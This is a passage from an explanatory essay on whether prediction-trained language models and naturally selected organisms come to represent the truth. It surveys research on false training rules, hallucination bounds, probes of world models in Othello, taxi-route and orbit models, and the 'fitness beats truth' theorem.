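The investor's profit depends on how companies perform, so accurate beliefs about companies help her. A language model's loss depends on what people wrote, so the model is more like a man betting on what tomorrow's newspaper will print. Learning about football helps him predict the sports page, because newspapers print the real scores. To predict the horoscopes, he should learn what astrologers tend to write, and whether astrology is true doesn't affect his winnings.

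Truth therefore helps most where the text records how things turned out, or where a true rule replaces a lot of memorising. The numbers from 0 to 999 form a million ordered pairs, and a network that can add them doesn't need to store a million sums. But a false rule can be just as compact as a true one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours true rules over false ones. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. To measure the correct solution's share, he compared it with all the wrong solutions that his program could have generated. Comparing it with only one would have overstated its share by ignoring the probability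 given to the others.

When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0% of the probability in a model with 86 million weights. When every error came from one consistent false rule, it got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. The shortfall below 50% shrank when he compared only solutions of equal length, and he concluded that these models had no preference for the true rule. He found the same with Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". When 60% of solutions contained the consistent error, models preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

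| Errors in the training text | Share of probability on the correct solution, model with 86 million weights |
|---|---|
| Random, a different kind of slip each time | 59.0% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% |
| What matching the frequencies would give | 50.0% |

A perfect predictor of this text would give the correct solution exactly 50%, so the loss does not explain the nine extra points for random errors. They must come from how a limited network learns. The obvious explanation is that the correct method is a single pattern, while random slips have none. Krestnikov tested a version of this by adding more and more constants to a false rule, but the correct solution's share did not rise, and he withdrew the claim about compression that the paper's title still suggests. The share did depend on whether the model could predict which wrong answer would appear. When the model could learn this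 from the problem, the share fell to about 43%, though the correct solution still had more probability than the particular wrong answer in the text. The model did favor the correct solution over one consistent false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov could not explain why. This is one author's work on models with at most about 3 billion weights, so it doesn't show how strong these effects are in the large models that people use.

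The experiments still give a reason to expect different results for different kinds of error. People who misremember a date tend to misremember it in different ways, while those who get it right all agree, so the true date stands out, whereas a shared myth is as consistent as a fact. But Krestnikov's false systems had no consequences outside their own text, and many real falsehoods do. If a website overstates the length of a bridge, its figure will clash with journey times, maps and engineering reports. Representing the true length helps a model predict all of these texts. So truth should be easier to learn than a model of what people say where many writers observed different consequences of a fact and wrote about it independently, but harder where writers mostly copy one another.

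A state that looks like knowledge of the truth may instead represent something close to it. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would be hard to distinguish from truth by testing a model on uncontroversial sentences, such as "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". They are also hard to separate in pretraining, because a model that represented any of them would make the same predictions about facts like the capital of France. The properties differ where the experts are wrong. Doctors long blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found in the 1980s that a bacterium was usually responsible. A model trained on medical writing from 1975 would have lowered its loss by connecting ulcers with stress, because textbooks, doctors and patients all did. Representing the bacterium's role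 could have helped it predict only text that experts had not already interpreted, such as records of which patients relapsed after which treatments.

### Models that repeat popular mistakes

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, which tests for such repeated mistakes using questions that many people get wrong, for example whether blood type influences personality. As Joshi and colleagues recount, Lin and her co-workers found that language models repeated these human falsehoods and that larger models were generally less truthful. This is what we would expect from the example of the 40% answer, because a better predictor of text is also better at predicting popular mistakes. A year later, Jason Wei, Yi Tay and Quoc Le found that truthfulness fell at first as models grew, then rose again at larger scales. The larger models may have become better at telling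 sources apart, though the scores alone don't show that this is the cause.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether a model that gives false answers might still be able to give true ones. They took Alpaca, a model already trained on some instructions, and trained it further on truthful answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Training on untruthful answers instead cut it to 10%. The training questions were about unrelated facts, so they can't have taught the model the new answers. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. The most likely explanation is that the model already had many of the true answers, and the training changed which kind of writer it imitated.

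Joshi and colleagues mention a less flattering possibility, that a model could improve on TruthfulQA just by learning to say "no", which is often correct because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of popular misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that further training can bring out falsehoods across topics than that it can bring out truths. All these results come from papers published between 2021 and 2023, and Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces some errors of this kind.

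### Facts that appear only once

Language models repeat popular mistakes because their training text contains them. They also produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays or, in Kalai and Vempala's example, who ate what for lunch last Tuesday and where. The rate of these falsehoods depends on how many such facts the text mentions only once.

If one mention of a fact is removed at random from the training text, the remaining text lacks that fact only if this was its sole mention. The chance of this is the share of mentions whose fact appears only once. The next mention written after training is in almost the same position, so it has almost the same chance of stating a fact that the training text lacks. A model that matches the text must therefore reserve about that much probability for facts it has never seen. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and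 false candidates usually far outnumber true ones, so most of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala state the bound as follows, where a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that the model generates, n is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

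The result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, assuming that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. (The paper's discussion of the formula gives the constants as 60 and 6, which makes little difference when n is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.) Calibration here applies to pieces of information, not tokens. If half of all lunch posts appear only once, about half of a calibrated model's lunch statements will be false.

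Kalai and colleagues derived a more general limit by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to label a given statement as valid or as an error. Their test set for this task is half valid statements, drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half errors, picked at random from the set E of all plausible errors. Any language model can do the labelling. It labels a statement as valid if its probability for the statement is above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. If V is the set of valid statements, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

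$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{label}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{label}}$ is the share of the test set that the model labels wrongly. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and their total probability in the text.

The proof adds up the errors that wrong labels imply. If the model labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates such errors at least as often as a random pick from E would. If the model labels a valid statement as an error, it gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. Suppose the wrongly labelled valid statements have a total probability of m in the text. Apart from the gap δ, the model must give a total of at least m to the statements it labels as errors. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid statements,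 and the rest goes to real errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of wrong label affects only half of the test set.

For birthdays, the bound is close to the actual error rate. If the training text never mentions a person, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. That label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half of the test set, so $\text{err}_{\text{label}}$ is 0.5 and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

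For arbitrary facts in general, Kalai and colleagues allow the model to answer "I don't know", and they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

N is the number of training examples, and sr is the share of them whose question the text answers exactly once. The term $\min_c |E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the lower bound on its error rate is 18.0% with 100 million examples. With one million, the bound falls to 7.7%. The paper also describes a calibrated procedure whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so the bound is nearly exact for large training sets.

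The comparison with labelling also applies to errors unrelated to rare facts. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't use the first word of "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the sentence begins equally often with "he" and "she", the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

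Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid all errors by answering only the questions covered by a database of answers and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to all others. Such a program would be badly calibrated and would predict text poorly, because people who write about somebody's birthday usually state the date.

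## Do predictive models in fact contain accurate models of the world?

Pretraining can reward an accurate internal model of the world, but only experiments can show whether trained networks have one. Most of these experiments give a network only sequences of moves from a small artificial world, such as a board game or a street plan. Researchers know the true state of that world at every step, so they can compare it with the network's internal state. With ordinary text, they would first have to establish what the facts are.

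### How to look inside a network

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces, for every token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations, and the next layer computes its own activations from them. A probe is a small program that takes activations as input and predicts a fact, such as whether a certain square of a board is empty. Researchers train the probe on cases where they know the answer and test it on new ones. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can detect information encoded in more complex ways.

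If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A botanist can read the rainfall in 1950 from a tree's rings, though the tree does nothing with that information. A powerful probe can also compute something that the network never computed. If the activations only list the moves so far, for instance, the probe itself might work out the position on the board. To guard against this, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does.

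In a stronger test, researchers change the activations to represent a different state of affairs, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output fits the altered state. If the output stays the same, the network was probably not using the information in that form. Following Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann hold that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the pattern could be wrong. To illustrate information without use, they describe a forecaster whose uncle's stock tips are always wrong. The forecaster predicts well by reversing the tips, but his forecasts aren't his uncle's beliefs, because the uncle invests according to his own predictions.

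### A board the network never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in transcripts of games. The transcripts listed only the squares played, such as C5 or E3, so the network never received the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs.

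One version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The game has far too many possible sequences for memorisation to explain this. As a further check, Li and colleagues removed from the training set every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

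They then trained probes to label each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the random network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories. The network encodes whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, and the two colours swap these roles every turn. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time. This coding suits the task because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

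To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that one disc had the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted every missing or extra move as an error. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, and the predictions after the edit averaged 0.12. They repeated the test with 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the network had no similar examples to copy, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got about the same result by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer.

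After such an edit, the network represents a false board and predicts moves that fit it. The representation therefore meets the conditions for a world model: it carries information, the network uses it, and it can be wrong. This is good evidence that training on prediction alone can produce a world model in the sense used here.

However, the network doesn't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often finds them in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the internal board still changes the predictions at that stage, so the network probably uses a shortcut alongside the board.

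Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extend the result beyond one small network in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. They also report that the different models learned very similar board features.

### Tracking what nobody can see

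The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but a reader of ordinary text has to guess much of the situation that produced it. According to probability theory, the best strategy for a predictor in such cases is to keep a probability for each possible hidden state and update it with every new token.

Suppose the weather alternates between wet spells, in which it rains on 80% of days, and dry spells, in which it rains on 20%. Each spell has a 90% chance of lasting into the next day. A forecaster sees only whether it rains, and begins by giving a wet spell a probability of 0.5. After one rainy day, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.8. Because the spell may end overnight, she should give a wet spell tomorrow a probability of 0.74 and rain tomorrow a probability of 0.64. After a second rainy day, her probabilities for the next day rise to 0.84 and 0.70. The probabilities she gives to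 the hidden states make up her belief state. The reader in the earlier example also updated a belief state, by raising the probability that a passage came from a textbook from 0.5 to 0.94 after one correct answer.

Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested whether transformers do anything like this by training them on sequences from artificial sources with hidden states. One source has three hidden states, so a belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one and can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal predictor would visit form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. When they projected the network's activations onto a suitable plane, they found nearly the same fractal. The match was closer in networks with a lower loss.

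This adds to the Othello result because the network represented degrees of uncertainty about something that never appears in its input. But the evidence comes from reading the network's activations, and the link with lower loss is only indirect evidence that the network uses this representation. The sources were also tiny compared with whatever produces human text.

### Legal turns and a broken map

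The best-known negative result comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. The street plan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers from scratch on shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with slightly altered distances, or random walks. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time between pairs of places it hadn't seen together in training.

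If a navigation model makes only legal turns, that is weak evidence that it contains a map of the streets. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" shows why with an invented game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7 on every move contains no information about the state of the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

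Their own test compares two different partial routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so a model that tracked the taxi on an accurate map would accept the same continuations after both. On this compression test, where 1 is a perfect score, the model trained on random walks scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

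Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fit each model's routes. The maps looked little like Manhattan, with streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not like random slips. The shortest-path model also performed badly with detours. Replacing 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest cut the share of valid rides from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The model trained on random walks was much more robust, with 93% of rides valid when half the turns were detours.

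They found a similar gap in eight language models of the time, which they tested on logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 got every puzzle right but scored only 0.21 on the compression test. This means that when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often accepted different further statements after each set.

### What a look inside the taxi model found

A model with an accurate map can still give wrong routes if it mistakes its position, as a taxi driver can. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activations of the random-walk model and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at one layer at least 90% of the time. They could also recover the intersection that each legal turn leads to in 89.2% of cases.

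They then tested whether the model uses this map. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. They then edited the activations to change the taxi's encoded position from one intersection to the other. The model's next turn was correct for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they edited in random intersections. A separate internal state encoded the direction of the destination. When they removed that state, the model's turns stayed legal, but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

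The illegal turns came mostly from mistakes about the taxi's location. The model stores thousands of intersections in a space too small to keep them fully apart, so their codes overlap. The code for the correct intersection is normally the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has already made 60 or more moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of the positions in the training routes met both conditions, compared with 5.4% of those in the test. The code for another intersection can then become stronger than the correct one, and the model outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection.

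To confirm this, Beckmann and colleagues added the code for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This fixed only part of the problem, particularly on the compression test, so errors of location may not explain all the failures. But the broken map that Vafa and colleagues drew poorly reflected the map inside this model.

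The two models trained on shortest paths are a different matter:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Intersections identified reliably | Turns whose next intersection a probe recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest paths, altered distances | about 100% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

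The first two columns of figures come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues. For the models trained on shortest paths, the negative conclusion of 2024 still holds. But in these models too, Vafa and colleagues' probe found the current intersection for over 90% of positions, probably because a few busy intersections account for most positions. The table counts every intersection equally.

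A driver who always takes the best route never has to work out where he is after a wrong turn, and can get by with habits such as following an avenue until the right cross street. Random walks enter each intersection from every side and leave it by every exit, so an accurate map improves the predictions much more often. But the random-walk model also trained on far more routes (91 million, compared with 31 million and 2.9 million for the other two models), so the difference may come partly from the amount of data.

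Othello shows the same pattern. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 games from human championships, and it predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. On Vafa and colleagues' tests, the network trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly. The championship games were better played, but there were far fewer of them and they covered far fewer positions.

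### Five laws of gravity

Planetary motion provides a harder test, because the history of astronomy includes two successful ways of predicting it. Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse, which was enough to say where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies, which is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them:

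$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. They then tested what the model had learned by training it further on a few examples of a related task and checking how it predicted the rest. If its internal state recorded positions, velocities and masses, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn any simple quantity that depends on them.

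The model did poorly at the new task of predicting the force on each planet. Researchers trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, divided its predictions into five samples, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each sample. The program found a different formula each time, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

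Part of this failure may have a physical cause. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass is, so a record of its positions contains almost no information about that mass. This doesn't explain why three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which can be worked out from the positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason for the missing distance. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and every token began with a random code. The network therefore had to learn from the data that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. The token codes reproduced the real coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, too low for reliable distances.

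They then trained small transformers on a simpler problem, with one planet orbiting a fixed star, and used ordinary numbers as coordinates. They varied how many earlier positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force more precisely (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

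The second result follows from the mathematics. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step t, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $\vec a$ the acceleration, then approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term is the effect of the force. A network that is given only two positions and accurately predicts the third has in effect computed the force, but with a hundred positions it can fit a curve instead.

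The networks with the longer history also had the lower prediction error, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training on prediction alone therefore led to Kepler's description, and Newton's appeared only when the researchers took away information. Kepler's description shouldn't count as a false belief, since the orbits really are ellipses. But if a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse, that description would fail, while the force law would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the force can cope with such unfamiliar cases.

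### Why a low loss can leave a patchwork

In the same 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues took a network that already predicted Othello moves and trained it to write out the full board. The boards it wrote were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right ones. The study also found that, when extrapolating, several kinds of network tended to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both.

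Beckmann and colleagues found this grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same exits have similar codes. They also followed a smaller model through training, and its codes showed which turns were legal before they reliably distinguished individual intersections. The grouping persisted, and it helped limit the damage when the model mistook its location, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too. So grouping by legal moves doesn't show that a network lacks a map.

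The order in which these abilities develop makes sense given the loss. Confusing two intersections with different exits raises the loss immediately, while confusing two with the same exits raises it only if the error affects a later turn, and the model may have corrected its position by then. The model may never learn a distinction that rarely affects later predictions in the training data.

This fits the schema from the discussion of evolved minds, in which a process that rewards X gives reason to expect Y only if Y makes a difference to X. Here Y is one coherent model of the world, which lowers the loss only if the training text often contains situations that local rules would get wrong. The shortest-path models are an example of what can happen when it doesn't. Their predictions were almost always legal and usually optimal, but they failed when forced off the usual routes. Theorems that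 successful agents must have world models don't solve this problem, because they assume success at a wide range of goals, and predicting shortest paths is a narrow one.

So premise three of the proposed disanalogy, that pretraining rewards accurate prediction, can be true of a network that has no accurate model of the world. This weakens the contrast with natural selection, since an animal that copes well in its usual surroundings may also rely on rules of thumb that fail elsewhere. The result for the random-walk model equally weakens the opposite inference, because failures on a new task don't show that a network lacks an accurate model. Calling a network a "world model" settles little here, since researchers use the term loosely, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Zhu's own broad definition includes any learned representation of some aspect of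 an environment that supports prediction, which even a shortest-path model might meet.

### Probes for truth in a language model

For a model trained on ordinary text, the closest thing to the Othello board would be a state that represents which statements are true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to find such a state, using lists of true and false sentences about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann then repeated this with LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion weights that had only been pretrained. They trained each probe on all subjects but one and tested it on the subject left out. Probes tested on scientific facts were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer.

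They then negated the same kind of sentence, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and the probes were right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe that responded to truth should do about equally well on the original and negated sentences. One that ignored the word "not" would be right on negations about as often as it was wrong on the original facts, or 17% to 19% of the time. The actual scores lie between these two predictions, so the probes were probably responding to a mixture of things. Training them on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies raised their accuracy on negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

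Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method for training probes without labels. A probe assigns probabilities to a sentence and its negation, and is trained to make them add up to one and lie far from one half, as a confident and consistent believer's would. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method, the probes were right between 50% and 57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. They gave ordinary sentences an average probability of about 0.97 or more and negated ones 0.04 or less, which meets both training requirements whether or not the sentences are true.

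Later work better explained the failure on negations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements separate along a direction in the activations of sufficiently large models, and that editing activations along it affects whether the model treats a statement as true. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found two directions, one that separates true from false in the same way for ordinary and negated sentences, and another that does so with the opposite sign when a sentence is negated. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences picks up both directions and therefore fails on negations. Training on both kinds of sentence can isolate the stable direction.

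At least for short factual sentences, these results undercut the argument that the failed probes show models have no representation of truth. They don't settle whether the stable direction represents truth or a property that usually coincides with it. Telling these apart requires many statements that the usual sources get wrong but researchers get right, and such statements are hard to collect.

A model may also contain the right information but not use it when it answers. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Michael Lepori and others, who found that language models can build a representation from a prompt but sometimes fail to use it when a task requires it. The model would then give a wrong answer despite having an accurate internal state, as the taxi model did when it produced an illegal turn even though the correct position was still readable.

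## When does selection for success favour accurate beliefs?

The shortest-path taxi models showed that scoring a system on its predictions doesn't guarantee an accurate model of the world. The proposed contrast with evolution also depends on the claim that processes which reward only outcomes, such as natural selection and reward-based training, don't favour accurate beliefs. Some psychologists think they have proved this for perception, in a theorem called "fitness beats truth".

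### Three patches and two labels

Suppose three patches of ground hold 10, 50 and 90 units of water. An animal goes thirsty at the first and may drown at the last, so the patches give it 2, 10 and 2 units of fitness. Fitness here measures how much a choice adds to survival and reproduction. The animal repeatedly chooses between two of the patches, with every pair equally likely.

One animal can see all three amounts. Another has only two labels, red for the patches with 10 and 90 units and green for the patch with 50, and it has the correct average payoff for each label. Both animals earn 10 whenever the 50-unit patch is one of the pair and 2 when the pair is the other two patches, so both average 22/3, or 7.33. If using a third label takes any extra energy, selection favours the animal with two labels, even though it can't tell 10 units from 90.

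Now suppose the animal's needs change, so that the patches with 10, 50 and 90 units are worth 2, 2 and 10. The two red patches are worth 6 on average and the green patch is worth 2, so the two-label animal always prefers red. It gets 2 when it meets the patches with 10 and 50 units, and 10 when it meets those with 50 and 90. When it meets those with 10 and 90, both are red, so it picks blindly and gets 6 on average. Its overall average falls to 6, while the animal with full vision still averages 7.33.

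Moving the labels around only changes which payoffs cause the trouble:

| What the animal can tell apart | Payoffs 2, 10, 2 | Payoffs 2, 2, 10 | Payoffs 10, 2, 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three amounts | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 50 from the other two | 7.33 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.44 |
| 90 from the other two | 6.00 | 7.33 | 6.00 | 6.44 |
| Nothing | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

If the three sets of payoffs are equally common, the third label is worth having as long as it uses less than 0.89 units of payoff per choice. The animal can't avoid needing it by tuning its labels to the average payoff, because every patch has the same average payoff of 4.67 across the three sets, and the labels would not distinguish between patches.

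In every column of the table, selection depends only on the payoff. Whether it favours an animal that can tell 10 units from 90 depends on how many different payoffs the animal has to deal with.

### The theorem

Donald Hoffman, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that perception in general resembles the two-label animal's. His interface theory compares what we see to a computer desktop. Two files may appear in the same folder although the computer stores them in different places on its disk, and the desktop is useful because it hides this. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which Hoffman wrote with Prakash, Stephens and others, argues for the theory with a theorem about two strategies.

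In their set-up the world can be in various states, each with a prior probability and a fitness payoff. The organism's senses turn each world state into one of a limited number of sensory states. It perceives several territories in this way and picks one. Both strategies use the same senses, and both use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each world state is given the sensory state. They differ in what they do next:

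- The Truth strategy keeps only the most probable world state for each territory, looks up that state's payoff, and picks the territory where it is highest.
- The Fitness-only strategy weights the payoff of every possible world state by its probability, and picks the territory with the highest expected payoff.

Their example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3, with prior probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Each food gives off one of two signals, which we can call a sweet and a sour smell. The foods worth 20 and 3 smell sweet a quarter of the time, and the food worth 4 smells sweet three quarters of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these figures:

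| Smell | Chance it is the food worth 20 | Worth 4 | Worth 3 | Payoff of the most probable food | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Sour | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 3 | 6.6 |

The Truth organism chooses the sweet food and earns 5 on average. The Fitness-only organism chooses the sour food, because it offers a one-in-five chance of the best food, and earns 6.6. In evolutionary competition, the Fitness-only organism would drive the Truth organism to extinction.

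The general proof is short. Fitness-only picks the territory with the highest expected payoff, so Truth can never do better, and the two can only tie if they rank the same territory first. For n sensory states, Prakash and colleagues put the chance of such a coincidence at 2/(n − 1), over all possible payoff functions and priors. Fitness-only therefore strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

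$$\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

"Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception" compares a strategy that tracks only payoffs with one that estimates the true state of the world. Across possible payoff functions and priors, the probability that the payoff strategy wins is at least 1/3 for four sensory states, 7/9 for ten, and about 0.98 for a hundred. The proof assumes that the payoff function, the prior and the working of the senses are fixed and known to the organism. The paper answers the objection that payoffs change in real life by arguing that both strategies face the same payoff function at any given moment, so the comparison comes out the same way each time.

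### What the Truth strategy throws away

The theorem's probability result is weaker than it looks. Prakash and colleagues get it by counting n ways for the two strategies to agree, against n(n − 1)/2 pairs of territories, as if the two choices were unrelated. They justify this by letting payoffs be almost any function, even one that changes sharply between neighbouring states. In nature, a patch with 51 units of water has about the same payoff as one with 50. If payoffs change gradually and the senses are reasonably sharp, the most probable state has about the same payoff as the other likely states, and the two strategies will usually choose the same territory.

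A more serious problem is that Truth is a weak opponent. Both organisms start with the same accurate probabilities, but Truth then discards everything except which possibility is most likely. It loses to Fitness-only much as a weather forecaster who reports "dry" whenever rain is less than 50% likely would lose to one who uses the actual percentages. Fitness-only also depends on accuracy. If it wrongly gave the best food a probability of 0.05 after a sour smell, and the others 0.2 and 0.75, it would expect only 4.05 from the sour food, choose the sweet one, and get 5 instead of 6.6. So the theorem ranks two ways of using accurate information, and it is far from showing that such information gives no selective advantage.

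Hoffman's side can reply that an organism doesn't need to hold the probabilities, since it could inherit the expected payoffs, 5 for sweet and 6.6 for sour. Prakash and colleagues doubt that perception involves inference about the objective world, and say they used the shared Bayesian framework only so that the two strategies could compete. The reply is correct as long as the payoffs stay fixed. But if the food worth 20 becomes worthless, the expected payoffs fall to 3.46 for sweet and 2.6 for sour. An organism with the inherited numbers keeps choosing sour, while one with the probabilities can recalculate and switch to sweet. The answer about changing payoffs therefore works only for an organism that gets the new expected payoffs from somewhere, and to work them out on the spot, it needs to know how likely each food is.

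Philosophers had already described useful misperception. A discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that perceives a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and so survives more often. It also mentions Adrienne Prettyman's work on real cases, in which systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision help people tell things apart. Peacocke's animal benefits because it uses the distance only to decide when to flee. If it also used its perception of distance to jump across streams, it would jump too short and fall in. An animal that perceived the distance correctly could be just as safe by fleeing sooner.

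### Animals with many goals

The most direct test of the fitness-beats-truth claim varies the number of goals. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) begins with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. For laying eggs, it can see very fresh and very salty pools as the same, since its eggs hatch in neither. But suppose it also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water. Vision tuned only to laying eggs would then be useless for finding food, and vice versa.

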